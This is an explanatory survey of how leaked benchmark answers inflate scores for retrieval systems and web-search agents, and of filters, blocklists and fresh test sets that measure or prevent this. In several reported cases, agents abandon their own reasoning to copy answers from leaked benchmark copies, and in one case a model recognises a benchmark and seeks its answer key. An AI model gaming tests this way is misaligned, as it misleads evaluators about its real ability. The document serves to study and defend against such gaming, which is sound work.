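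Removing every text that shares a 13-gram with a test item catches all exact copies of at least 13 words, but it also removes unrelated texts. Many AIME problems ask for an answer "in the form m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers". That phrase is 13 words long, so two unrelated problems that use it share a 13-gram. A 60-word problem has 48 13-grams, so if only this one matches, containment is 1/48, or about 2%. A containment threshold of, say, 50% would keep the unrelated problem and still remove a true copy.

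Questions with fewer than 13 words contain no 13-gram, so they pass all three filters. The developer can search for each of these questions as a single string. Differences in formatting can also hide a copy. If the program splits texts at spaces, "x^2 + 1" and "x²+1" have no word in common. The developer can catch more of these copies by removing punctuation, converting the text to lower case and putting formulas in one notation before counting n-grams.

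### One precedent, several thresholds

The 13-gram Jaccard filter became common in retrieval research through RETRO, a 2022 language model that retrieved from 1.7 trillion tokens. According to Shao and colleagues, RETRO's developers relied only on this filter, with an 80% threshold. Lyu and colleagues cite RETRO for their own filter but use 70%, and Arabzadeh and colleagues cite both and use 5%. Knowing that a team applied a 13-gram Jaccard filter is therefore of little use without knowing the threshold and the length of the texts.

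Shao and colleagues found that the 80% rule left near-identical documents in their trillion-token library. When testing how well a model predicts the next words of a passage, they also removed any document that shared 32 consecutive words with the text to be predicted. A copy is especially harmful in this test because it contains the exact words the model has to predict.

Shao and colleagues then compared three levels of filtering with Llama 2 7B: no filter, the two rules together, and a strict rule that removes any document sharing eight consecutive words. The model predicted much better without a filter, and its predictions got worse as the filter got stricter. They conclude that most of the benefit of retrieval in this test came from overlapping text. Retrieval still helped under the eight-word rule, so copying long runs of words can't explain all of the benefit.

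On Natural Questions, filtering made no significant difference. Shao and colleagues suggest that their library held few copies of those questions. But the questions are search queries, and many have fewer than 13 words, such as the eight-word question about who played Pink. A 13-gram filter can't match questions that short, which may be a simpler explanation. An unchanged score after filtering is therefore not evidence that the library held few copies.

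### How much of a gain disappears

Lyu and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after comparison of filtering in retrieval for reasoning. They tested Google search with Llama 3.1 8B and found that well-known benchmark questions often appeared in the results. They removed every paragraph that shared a 13-gram with the question and blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmark datasets.

| | MMLU | MMLU Pro | GPQA |
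|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 68.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Google, unfiltered | 73.1 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| Google, filtered | 70.5 | 42.8 | 31.9 |
| Gain before filtering | 4.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Gain after filtering | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of gain lost | 62% | 55% | 41% |

Without the filter, search would have appeared to help more than twice as much on MMLU and MMLU Pro. The drop on MMLU is about 150 of 5,700 questions, too many to attribute to chance. On GPQA, it is only about six of 448. In the same study, using only PDFs from the filtered results affected GPQA more than filtering did, raising the score to 34.6 from 31.9 with PDFs and web pages together.

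The share of the gain lost after filtering does not equal the share that came from leaks. It may overstate the effect of leaks because the filter also removed legitimate material, such as pages that quote the same definition or legal rule as the question. Google returned only ten pages per question, so a deleted paragraph may not have been replaced by an equally good one. The figure may also understate the effect, because reworded copies and copies of very short questions passed the filter.

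The evaluator can get a better estimate by reading a sample of a hundred deleted paragraphs and recording whether each contains the test question with its answer, the question alone, or only a shared phrase. If 70 of them contain only a shared phrase, much of the gain lost after the deletion may have been legitimate.

### When the question goes and the solution stays

Filtering sometimes raises scores. Lyu and colleagues tested eight single-source pools from CompactDS before and after removing paragraphs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 to any test question. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, rose slightly on GPQA and rose clearly on MATH. They suspect that repeated text from the question disrupts a model's step-by-step reasoning.

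The threshold offers another possible explanation for the rise on MATH. A paragraph that contains a 60-word question exceeds 0.7 only if it has at most 80 words, which leaves 20 for a solution. The filter therefore removes mostly bare questions, such as those in a list of exercises, and would usually keep a copy followed by a full solution in the same paragraph. A bare copy ranks high in the search results and takes one of the three or ten places without helping. Removing it can make room for a worked solution to a similar problem. If this explanation is right, the rise shows that the pool contained test questions, but not that the filter removed their answers.

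Filtering by paragraph can also delete a problem but keep its solution, because web pages often put the solution in the next paragraph. Both of Lyu and colleagues' filters had this weakness, since they compared each paragraph with the question. In a stored pool, the remaining solution is harder to retrieve because it looks less like the question. In Google results, however, the search engine has already chosen the page, perhaps because it contained the question, so the solution can still reach the model.

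The safer approach is to remove the whole document when any part of it matches a test item. For a long collection of problems, that would waste a lot of good material, so the developer can instead delete everything from the matching question to the start of the next one. If the solutions are all at the back, the developer also has to delete the matching solution there.

### The check on the trace corpus

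Arabzadeh and colleagues used a much lower threshold, 0.05, on their reasoning traces, which removed about 1.8% of the data. They then compared test questions with the traces that the retriever returned for them. No pair exceeded 0.05 on AIME, GPQA-Diamond or LiveCodeBench. The researchers take this as support for the filter, but the check largely repeats the filtering step because it uses the same measure and threshold.

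Even a threshold of 0.05 can be too high for texts this long. If a trace of average length (1,641 words) contained a 60-word question word for word, the Jaccard similarity would be 48/1,629, or about 0.03, and the trace would pass both the filter and the check. A trace containing a 300-word programming problem would score 0.18 and fail. The gap therefore matters most for short mathematics and science questions.

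Traces also tend to restate a problem instead of quoting it. The trace for the coin problem begins with a paraphrase, in which the task is to find the number of coins given a condition on the number of tails. The filter should therefore compare the test question with the source problem and, if they match, remove every trace and rewrite made from that problem. The two problems are about equally long, so Jaccard similarity works well, and an exact copy scores 1. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe removing "samples". Their filter was strict if these were source problems but lenient if they were whole traces.

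The filter has to run before the rewriting. They also argue that the rewritten traces carry less risk because less of the original wording remains, but a rewrite of a leaked solution still contains the method and, in their format, the final answer. Rewriting therefore makes the leak harder to detect but no less useful to the model.

These doubts matter little for AIME, whose test problems are newer than the source problems, and more for GPQA-Diamond, whose questions date from 2023.

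### Edits that n-grams miss

Changing a few words is enough to hide a copy. Replacing one word in the middle of a question alters all 13 of the 13-grams that contain it. The table shows how containment falls for a 60-word question when someone changes up to four words, at positions 13, 26, 39 and 52, the worst-case spacing for the 13-gram filter.

| Words changed | Containment, 13-grams | Containment, 8-grams |
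|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 46% | 70% |
| 3 | 19% | 55% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% |

If the version of Mary's problem with 17 cookies differs from the original by a single number, a containment filter would probably catch it. But changing the numbers in a problem that has one in every line can remove every 13-gram it shares with the original, even though the solution steps stay the same. Shorter n-grams tolerate more changes, but they also match more unrelated texts. Shao and colleagues note that eight-word overlaps are frequent even between documents that aren't near-duplicates.

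Translation removes almost all shared words at once, and a thorough paraphrase, like those in BRIGHT, does the same within one language.

Copies are also harder to find when problems include pictures. For *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a knowledge base from six mathematics benchmarks, four of which include images. They removed overlaps with their test questions using regular expressions, patterns that match strings of characters. Text patterns can't detect that two problems use the same diagram, and different problems can have identical text, since a short instruction such as "find x" may accompany hundreds of different diagrams. One of the six benchmarks, MathVerse, takes 1,376 of its 2,612 problems from existing benchmarks, so a test problem can enter the knowledge base under another benchmark's name. For a Chinese university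 entrance exam, the researchers split the questions by year, which requires no text comparison. They put questions from 2010 to 2021 in the knowledge base and used those from 2022 and 2023 as the test.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, used one to clean datasets of science questions for training. Their datasets are for fine-tuning and not for retrieval, so any leak would reach the model's weights, but the same method can clean a retrieval pool. It has two steps:

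1. For each question in the dataset, an encoder finds the five most similar items among 13 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA, MATH and MedQA.
2. Llama 3.3 70B reads the question alongside each of the five and decides whether the two are paraphrases. If it says yes to any of the five, the question leaves the dataset.

Fan and colleagues applied this to three public datasets whose makers had already used n-gram filters, and to TextbookReasoning, their own collection of questions from university textbooks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the unfiltered and filtered versions of each dataset and averaged its scores over 14 benchmarks.

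| Dataset | Questions removed | Share of dataset | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | 19,000 | 7% | 55.31 | 53.68 |
| NaturalReasoning | 66,000 | 6% | 57.13 | 57.44 |
| Nemotron-Science | 164,000 | 27% | 56.60 | 56.15 |
| TextbookReasoning | 77,000 | 11% | 58.57 | 58.33 |

The number of questions removed suggests that n-gram filters miss many leaked questions. The scores are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues take the three drops as confirmation that the judge found leaked questions, and the one rise as a sign that NaturalReasoning had less contamination. By that reasoning, any result would support the filter. The drops also don't match the share of questions removed. SCP-116K lost 7% of its questions and 1.63 points, while Nemotron-Science lost 27% and 0.45 points.

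A smaller dataset could lower the score even if nothing had leaked. In the same paper, Fan and colleagues also trained on random selections from the cleaned datasets, which gives a rough idea of this effect. Keeping only 39% of Nemotron-Science lowered the score by 0.11 points, so size alone probably does not explain the 0.45-point drop. For TextbookReasoning, keeping 46% lowered the score by 2.15 points, so losing 11% could easily lower it by 0.24 points without any leak.

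Random selection is still an imperfect control because the judge removes the questions most similar to the test, and those would be the most useful practice even if none were copied from a benchmark. A fairer control would remove questions that are equally similar to test items but that a human has confirmed are different problems.

### The judge's errors

The judge removed 25% of the medical questions in TextbookReasoning, 25% of the biology questions, 12% of the physics questions and 4% of the mathematics questions. Benchmarks are unlikely to be the source of a quarter of the medical questions in university textbooks. Many facts can be asked about naturally in only a few ways, so two authors who independently ask which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy will write questions that look like paraphrases of each other, even though this is not a leak in the strict sense.

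Small error rates add up because the judge makes five decisions about each question. If it wrongly says yes with probability e each time, and the errors are independent, it wrongly removes a share of

1 − (1 − e)⁵

of the harmless questions. With e at 1%, that is 4.9%, or about 36,000 of the 729,000 questions in TextbookReasoning before this step. With e at 2%, it is 9.6%, or about 70,000, which is close to the 77,000 that the judge actually removed. Real errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the true figures would be lower. But the number of questions removed can't serve as a measure of contamination until someone has checked a sample by hand.

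The method can also miss copies. The judge compares only the pairs that the encoder selects, and Fan and colleagues used an encoder built for English, so the judge may never compare a question in another language with its translation. A judge prompted to find paraphrases could also reasonably treat a problem about ten cookies and the same problem about 17 cookies as different questions, so the developer should state in the prompt whether a problem with new numbers counts as a copy.

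To measure both kinds of error, a person can label a few hundred pairs without seeing the judge's decisions. Half should be pairs the judge flagged, and the rest should come from the most similar pairs it didn't flag, because a random sample of unflagged pairs would contain almost no copies.

### Filtering after retrieval

Comparing every test question with every document in a huge library is expensive. Shao and colleagues avoid this by filtering after the search:

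1. Retrieve the 1,000 documents that best match the test question.
2. Remove those that overlap too much with the question.
3. Give the model the three highest-ranked documents that remain.

The filter checks each document separately, so the result is the same as cleaning the whole library first, as long as at least three documents are left. A test with 200 questions needs only 200,000 comparisons, however large the library is.

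This order also makes a language-model judge practical. If the judge reads the top 20 entries for each of 200 questions, it makes 4,000 decisions, whereas Fan and colleagues' method needed more than three million for TextbookReasoning alone. The judge reads every entry that could reach the model, so there is no need for a separate encoder, which could fail to pair a copy with its test item. Entries that the retriever never returns can't leak anything. The developer can first remove exact copies with a containment filter, then use the judge to look for paraphrases among the rest.

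Filtering after retrieval, like hiding single entries, comes too late if the developer has already distilled the library into lessons or trained the retriever on it.

A developer can test any filter by planting copies of test items in a duplicate of the pool. For each of 50 items, the developer adds an exact copy of the question and solution inside a long page, the same text with four words changed, a version with different numbers, a translation, and the solution without the question. The developer then runs the retriever and the filter and counts how many planted texts of each kind would reach the model. If none of the 50 exact copies gets through, the true miss rate for exact copies could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The counts for the other versions show which other kinds of copy the filter fails to catch.

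## Answer lookup when the system searches the live web

Many systems are search agents that work on the live web, so they have no stored pool to filter. The model decides what to search for, opens pages and searches again until it is ready to answer. When tested on a public benchmark, such an agent may find the questions together with their answers. The evaluator needs to measure both how often this happened and how much it added to the score, because an agent gains nothing from finding the answer to a question it would have got right anyway.

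### Copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity in May and June 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They logged the web address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged an answer if one of those addresses contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. The table gives the share of answers they flagged.

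| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the reference answer in a copy of HLE and gave that instead. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face are open only to users who request access, but the agents found copies that other users had uploaded without this restriction.

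The check misses copies on other sites and copies on Hugging Face under another name. It can also flag harmless pages, since for HLE it looks for the letters "hle", which appear in "athlete". A matching address doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer. The rates are specific to Perplexity's search tool. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

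On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions, and sometimes worse. These comparisons use different questions, so they mix the effect of the leak with differences in difficulty. To separate the two, Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed that leaks had helped Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, which the first comparison had not shown.

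### Blocking one site, or everything after a date

Han and colleagues then ran the full benchmarks under four restrictions: no search, Hugging Face blocked, only Hugging Face allowed, and only pages dated before the benchmark's release.

Search raised scores substantially on HLE and SimpleQA. With search, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of this gain, which is unsurprising because the check flagged at most 3% of answers. GPQA scores barely changed under any restriction, so the agents could answer most of those questions without the web, by reasoning or from memory.

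Blocking Hugging Face had only a small effect, but the remaining gain could still come partly from answer lookup, because copies of the test data also exist on other sites. Lyu and colleagues' filter for Google results covered all sites and removed more than half of the gain on MMLU and MMLU Pro.

The date restriction lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but scores stayed well above those without search. Pages published after the release therefore seem to have helped. Some may have been copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been new research on the same subject, which is legitimate help. If so, the drop overstates the effect of leaks.

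In another respect, the drop understates the effect of answer lookup, because Perplexity's filter relies on the date stored with each page and may let through pages without one. A page can also have an old date but new content, for example if someone posts a test question in the comments under a 2022 article. A date filter on live search is therefore useful only alongside other safeguards.

### Three grades of leak in medical benchmarks

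Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on the whole web. They ran most of their tests with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because its logs show every search, page and reasoning step. They detected each of their three grades of leak differently:

1. **The benchmark's name in the search results.** A program compares the addresses with a list of patterns, which includes dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites and the names of the benchmarks.
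2. **The question without its answer.** A program finds the longest run of characters that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. **The question with its answer.** A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page alongside the question and the reference answer. It reports a leak only if the page repeats long stretches of the question word for word and gives the correct answer with it.

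Human reviewers agreed with the language model on 37 of the 39 leaks it flagged on MedQA. On part of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for medical licensing exams, it raised no false alarms and found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. The 83% figure is based on very few cases, because the model flagged only ten leaks in the whole benchmark. The model's instructions also exclude similar questions with different numbers or patient details, so the study counts copies but not near-duplicates.

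The table shows how often Tongyi Deep Research found a test question together with its answer. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedXpertQA from licensing and specialist exams. For MMLU and MedMCQA, Wang and colleagues used only the longer half of the questions, which are less likely to test simple recall. The last two columns are calculated from their results for separate groups of questions. For MMLU and MedMCQA, combining those groups gives a score about 0.2 points below the overall score they report.

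| Benchmark | Items | Items with a leaked answer | Score, search off | Score, search on | Score, search on, leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5 | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
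| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.4 | 40.6 | 40.3 |

Leaving out the leaked items lowers the score by 2.5 points on MedMCQA, 1.5 points on the HLE questions and less than half a point on the other four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, citing the HLE questions. That figure matches the gap between the overall score (24.8) and the score on questions whose search results showed no suspicious address (20.8). But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most about two points. The 4% figure therefore depends on counting suspicious addresses as leaks, and the study's other results offer little support for that.

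### Why a benchmark's name in the results predicts little

If suspicious addresses were a good sign of cheating, the agent should score higher on questions where they appear. It scored higher on those questions in four of the six benchmarks, but lower in MedQA (88.0% with suspicious addresses, 92.8% without) and MedMCQA (86.1% with, 90.2% without).

One reason is that an address in the search results rarely leads to an answer. On MedXpertQA, suspicious addresses came up for 994 questions, but the agent found the answer for only 23 of them. The list of patterns is also broad. It includes all of GitHub and the bare words "question" and "test", so a page about a blood test can match. Finally, an agent tends to search more on hard questions and so sees more addresses, some of which will match by chance. The flagged group may therefore contain more hard questions.

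The same doubts apply to Han and colleagues' first comparison, which also relied on web addresses. Their rerun avoids the problem because it compares results on the same question.

### Before and after the agent finds an answer

Wang and colleagues also checked the agent's current answer at the step when it found a leak and again one step later. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 89.7% on MedQA and by 40 to 80 points on the other benchmarks. In one log, the agent found a MedQA question on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer posted there.

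Most of the large jump on MedQA comes from the study's scoring, which counts a step as wrong if the agent has not yet proposed an answer. The jump therefore mainly shows that the agent answers soon after it finds a leak. With search off, the same agent gets 89.0% of all MedQA questions right, so it would probably have answered many of the leaked ones correctly in the end.

A second analysis supports this reading. At any given step on MedQA, an agent that had already found a leaked answer was about four times as likely to reach the correct answer as one that had not. Finding only a suspicious web address or the question text did not increase that likelihood.

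### How much leaks add to a score

The formula from the first section also applies to live search:

inflation = c × (B − A)

As before, c is the share of leaked items and B is the accuracy on them. A must now be the accuracy on those same items without the leak, rather than the system's general accuracy, because the agent's behaviour determines which items leak, and they may be easier or harder than the rest.

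For Han and colleagues' HLE result, c is 3.4%. If the 15% drop is in percentage points, the inflation is about half a point. They argue that even small leaks can decide rankings on HLE, citing a 2.2-point gap between two OpenAI models. Half a point would not reverse that ranking, though it could matter for models with closer scores.

For MedMCQA, c is 24.3% and B is 94.9%, but A is unknown. Leaving out the 507 leaked items shows how the agent did on the other questions, which is not how it would have done on these 507 without the answers. The estimate depends heavily on what one assumes:

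| Assumed accuracy on the 507 items without leaks | Inflation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 points |
| 84.7%, as on the other items | 2.5 points |
| 61.7%, as on items where the agent found only the question | 8.0 points |

The last row uses 115 items for which the agent found the question online but, according to the detector, not the correct answer. Comparing against these items may make the inflation look too large, even though people have also posted these questions on the web. The detector looks for the reference answer, so a page that gives the question with a wrong answer falls into this group, and the agent may have copied that wrong answer. Finding A requires running the 507 questions again with the leaking pages blocked.

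The formula also explains how leaks can be common yet add little to a score. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, the first 100 questions of MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Since it missed only three questions without search, leaks could hardly add more than three points. Even if leaks caused the whole two-point gain, accuracy on the 60 leaked questions would have risen by only 3.3 points, because 0.60 × 3.3 is 2.

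Gemini's score could still be inflated despite the small gain, because MedQA has been public since 2020 and the model may have memorized some answers. A 60% leak rate could also raise scores much more on other benchmarks. If an agent would get 40% of the leaked items right without help and 95% with the answers in view, the same leak rate would add 33 points.

### When the source of a question counts as a leak

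Wang and colleagues also tested Valyu, a commercial agent that can search curated sources such as PubMed. Its search results contained no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions. They then tried PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Answers leaked for 65 of 100 questions according to the appendix, but the main text gives 78%.

They conclude that a specialised search tool is no protection when the benchmark comes from the same sources. The warning about overlap is right, but most of these cases may involve only the source article, which is not strictly a leak. In the standard version of PubMedQA, the model even receives the abstract with the question and still has to interpret the results.

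### What Anthropic blocked and rescored

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks made for searching, such as BrowseComp, instead of HLE or GPQA. But BrowseComp had also leaked by early 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes leaks on BrowseComp and HLE.

For HLE, Anthropic blocked certain web addresses in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Blocking them in both matters because search results include short extracts, which can reveal an answer before the agent opens a page. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read all the transcripts and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have found an answer in a discussion of HLE. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

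The card includes the full blocklist of 27 patterns. Some cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and Course Hero. Others cover a single post on X, one Hacker News thread or individual blog articles. Such specific entries suggest that Anthropic added them after finding leaks on those pages, and a list made this way can't include pages that nobody has noticed yet. The list can also miss addresses because of small differences in spelling. For example, the pattern "last-exam" blocks an address containing "last-exam" but not one containing "last_exam".

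Reading transcripts catches some, but not all, of the cases a blocklist misses. Within weeks of publishing the card, Anthropic ran an improved detector and found three more cases on HLE, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. It also found three more in the best single-agent run on BrowseComp, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), the model in one case recognised the benchmark and looked for the answer key.

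In a separate BrowseComp run with several agents working together, the detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran these 11, and the agents still got eight right. The published figures give every term in the formula, which is rare. The leaked share c is 11/1,266 and B − A is 3/11, so the inflation is 3/1,266, or 0.24 percentage points, which matches Anthropic's correction.

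The case also shows how much the rescoring method matters. Anthropic reported the first and third scores below, and the other two follow from its figures.

| Treatment of the 11 flagged answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep them as correct | 86.81 |
| Leave the questions out | 86.69 |
| Run them again with the leaks blocked | 86.57 |
| Mark them as wrong | 85.94 |

Marking flagged answers as wrong assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those questions honestly. This gives a useful lower limit on the score and discourages cheating, but it usually lowers the score too much. Rerunning the flagged questions gives the best estimate, though the agent may fail some of them by chance. To allow for this, the evaluator can also rerun some questions with unflagged correct answers and count how many the agent now gets wrong.

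Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again has an appendix listing the addresses blocked for HLE.

### The limits of logs and access controls

Outside evaluators often can't read transcripts the way Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues note that commercial agents usually provide only a summary and a list of sources. For Gemini, they had to compare the questions with the pages it had visited, then confirm each leak by hand. This method works only while the pages are still online and unchanged.

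A log should contain the searches, the extracts in the results and the text of every page as it was when the agent opened it. The evaluator can then apply the n-gram filters and language-model judges described for stored corpora to the text the agent received. Han and colleagues published their complete logs so that others could check the results. But they warn that shared logs can spread the questions to new places, so logs from a benchmark with restricted access should have the same restrictions.

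Agents can spread test material even if no one publishes a log. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's findings, reports that some commercial sites automatically create a permanent page for each search query. When agents search such a site during a test, parts of their work can end up in public web addresses, where later agents may find them. A blocklist made before the test would not include these pages.

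Measures taken by a benchmark's owner also have limits. Many datasets contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers identify the dataset and exclude it from training. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Requiring people to request access did not stop them from uploading copies either. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, so anyone who repeats their experiment may find a lower leak rate. Private test sets keep the questions off the web altogether, but they make the benchmark less open.

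### Fixed search corpora

Another option is to replace the web with a fixed collection of pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that support every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. Of the 1,266 questions, 830 passed.

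A collection with only evidence pages would make the search too easy. To add misleading pages, the researchers had a model split each question into about seven simpler queries, then saved the Google results for each query. The collection has 100,195 pages, averaging about six evidence pages and 76 misleading ones per question.

Every system searches the same pages, so evaluators can repeat a test and separate the model's effect on the score from the search tool's. Switching from keyword search to a neural retriever raised GPT-5's score from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4's from 15.5% to 36.1%. On the live web, where each company uses its own search engine, a reader could easily mistake a difference between search tools for a difference between models.

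The collection is small, and its makers built it around the questions. To see whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added millions of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million. They call this a tenfold increase, but by their figures it is nearly a hundredfold. The score of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that the ranking stays the same, but the neural retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two weak agents this way, so it is unclear how stronger ones would do.

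Chen and colleagues dropped 436 questions, which may also affect scores. For many of these, neither o3 nor the students could assemble complete evidence, and those questions may be harder than average. The fixed collection also needs the same filtering as any other corpus, because the researchers saved its pages after BrowseComp's release and it could include copies of the benchmark's questions.

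*CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses two later versions that address some of these problems. One has 232 questions, which agents answer by searching a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Nothing in that copy can derive from BrowseComp, which appeared in 2025. In the other version, agents search 553 million documents from a web corpus built independently of the benchmark. This version keeps a BrowseComp-Plus question only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirm that the corpus supports every step of the solution.

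Anthropic reported results on BrowseComp-Plus for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then used BrowseComp with live search for Claude Opus 4.6. Reporting both scores for the same model would show how much searching the live web changes the result, although the difference would reflect better coverage as well as leaked answers.

### Fresh questions

A fixed collection also can't remove what the model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without any tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. Some of these answers may come from copies of the benchmark in the training data, but a model with wide general knowledge can also answer questions it has never seen.

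The same researchers removed all the supporting pages from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let the models search the rest. On average, the models answered 26.1% of the questions without search and only 6.2% with it. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search to confirm it, then abandon a correct guess when they find no support. The remaining pages were there partly to mislead, so an ordinary failed search would probably lower accuracy less. Still, the result shows that a high score on a search benchmark can depend heavily on memory.

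To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days. The clues come from regularly updated sources, such as databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the researchers excluded widely reported events. Reviewers searched for older pages with the same information and dropped a question if those pages could replace all its recent evidence. They also dropped any question that at least one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

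Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 models scored lower than on BrowseComp. The table shows six of them, with scores averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

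The drops range from 14 to 36 points across the 11 models, although the abstract describes them as roughly 25 to 40. The order of the models also changes. DeepSeek v3.2 scores lowest of the 11 on BrowseComp, almost 17 points behind GLM 5.1, but does better than GLM 5.1 on the new questions.

The new questions don't seem harder to research. People who tried both sets using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This supports the researchers' view that the models lost the advantage of knowing the answers. But the models can't rely on either leaked pages or remembered facts for the new questions, so the drop in their scores doesn't show how much each had helped. Part of the drop could also come from the agents' search tool, if it covers recent and obscure pages less well than the tools people used.

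The LiveBrowseComp questions were fresh when written, but they are now on Hugging Face, the site where Han and colleagues found copies of other benchmarks, and later models may learn the facts in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) generates new questions automatically to address this. One agent writes questions from recent web pages, a second rejects sources that are unreliable or too widely covered, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The current set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and new questions replace those that have circulated too widely.

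Replacing questions makes it harder to compare results over time, because a lower score may come from a weaker system or harder questions. Systems being compared should answer the same set of questions at about the same time, and the evaluator should report when the questions appeared and when the test took place. For mathematics, recent news is of little use, so a fresh test needs new problems, such as those from the latest AIME. An agent that searches the web can find published solutions to these within days of the competition, so the test has to take place before the solutions appear or limit the agent to pages saved before then.

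## Testing whether a gain comes from reasoning or from lookup

When retrieval raises a score, the retrieved entries may have supplied a method or an answer, or the longer prompt may have changed the model's behavior. With a stored pool, the evaluator can test these explanations by changing the text given to the model and rerunning the test. The items, model, instructions, output limit and number of attempts all have to stay the same.

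To illustrate the control runs, suppose a system retrieves three solved problems for each of 200 mathematics problems and answers 150 correctly (75%).

### No retrieval, then random entries

The first control is to run the model without retrieval. In the invented example, the model gets 110 items right (55%) this way, so the gain to explain is 40 items, or 20 percentage points.

A model's baseline score without retrieval depends on memory as well as reasoning. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models this way on film questions from March 2024. Qwen2-72B answered 24.4% correctly, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with more recent training data, answered 43.9%. A model that has memorized more answers has less to gain from retrieval, so a smaller gain doesn't mean it is worse at using the retrieved entries.

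One way to detect memorized items is to check whether the model can reproduce them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses increasingly strict criteria. The model must reproduce the whole question, then also any options or accompanying passage, then also the reference answer. Even a match doesn't prove that the model memorized that item. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, and all four models tested reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of its test set, including two with almost no matches on other benchmarks. A model that knows one sentence of a pair can probably produce the other.

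The second run replaces the retrieved entries with random ones from the same pool, equal in number and length. If random entries help as much as retrieved ones, the relevance of the retrieved entries does not explain the gain, and the model may instead be imitating the entries' format or reasoning for longer. In the invented example, the model gets 114 answers correct with random entries, four more than with no retrieval.

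The random entries should come from the pool under test. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that random passages mostly left scores near or below the baseline, but they drew those passages from web pages rather than reasoning traces. Their result therefore can't be used to tell whether the format of a trace helps by itself.

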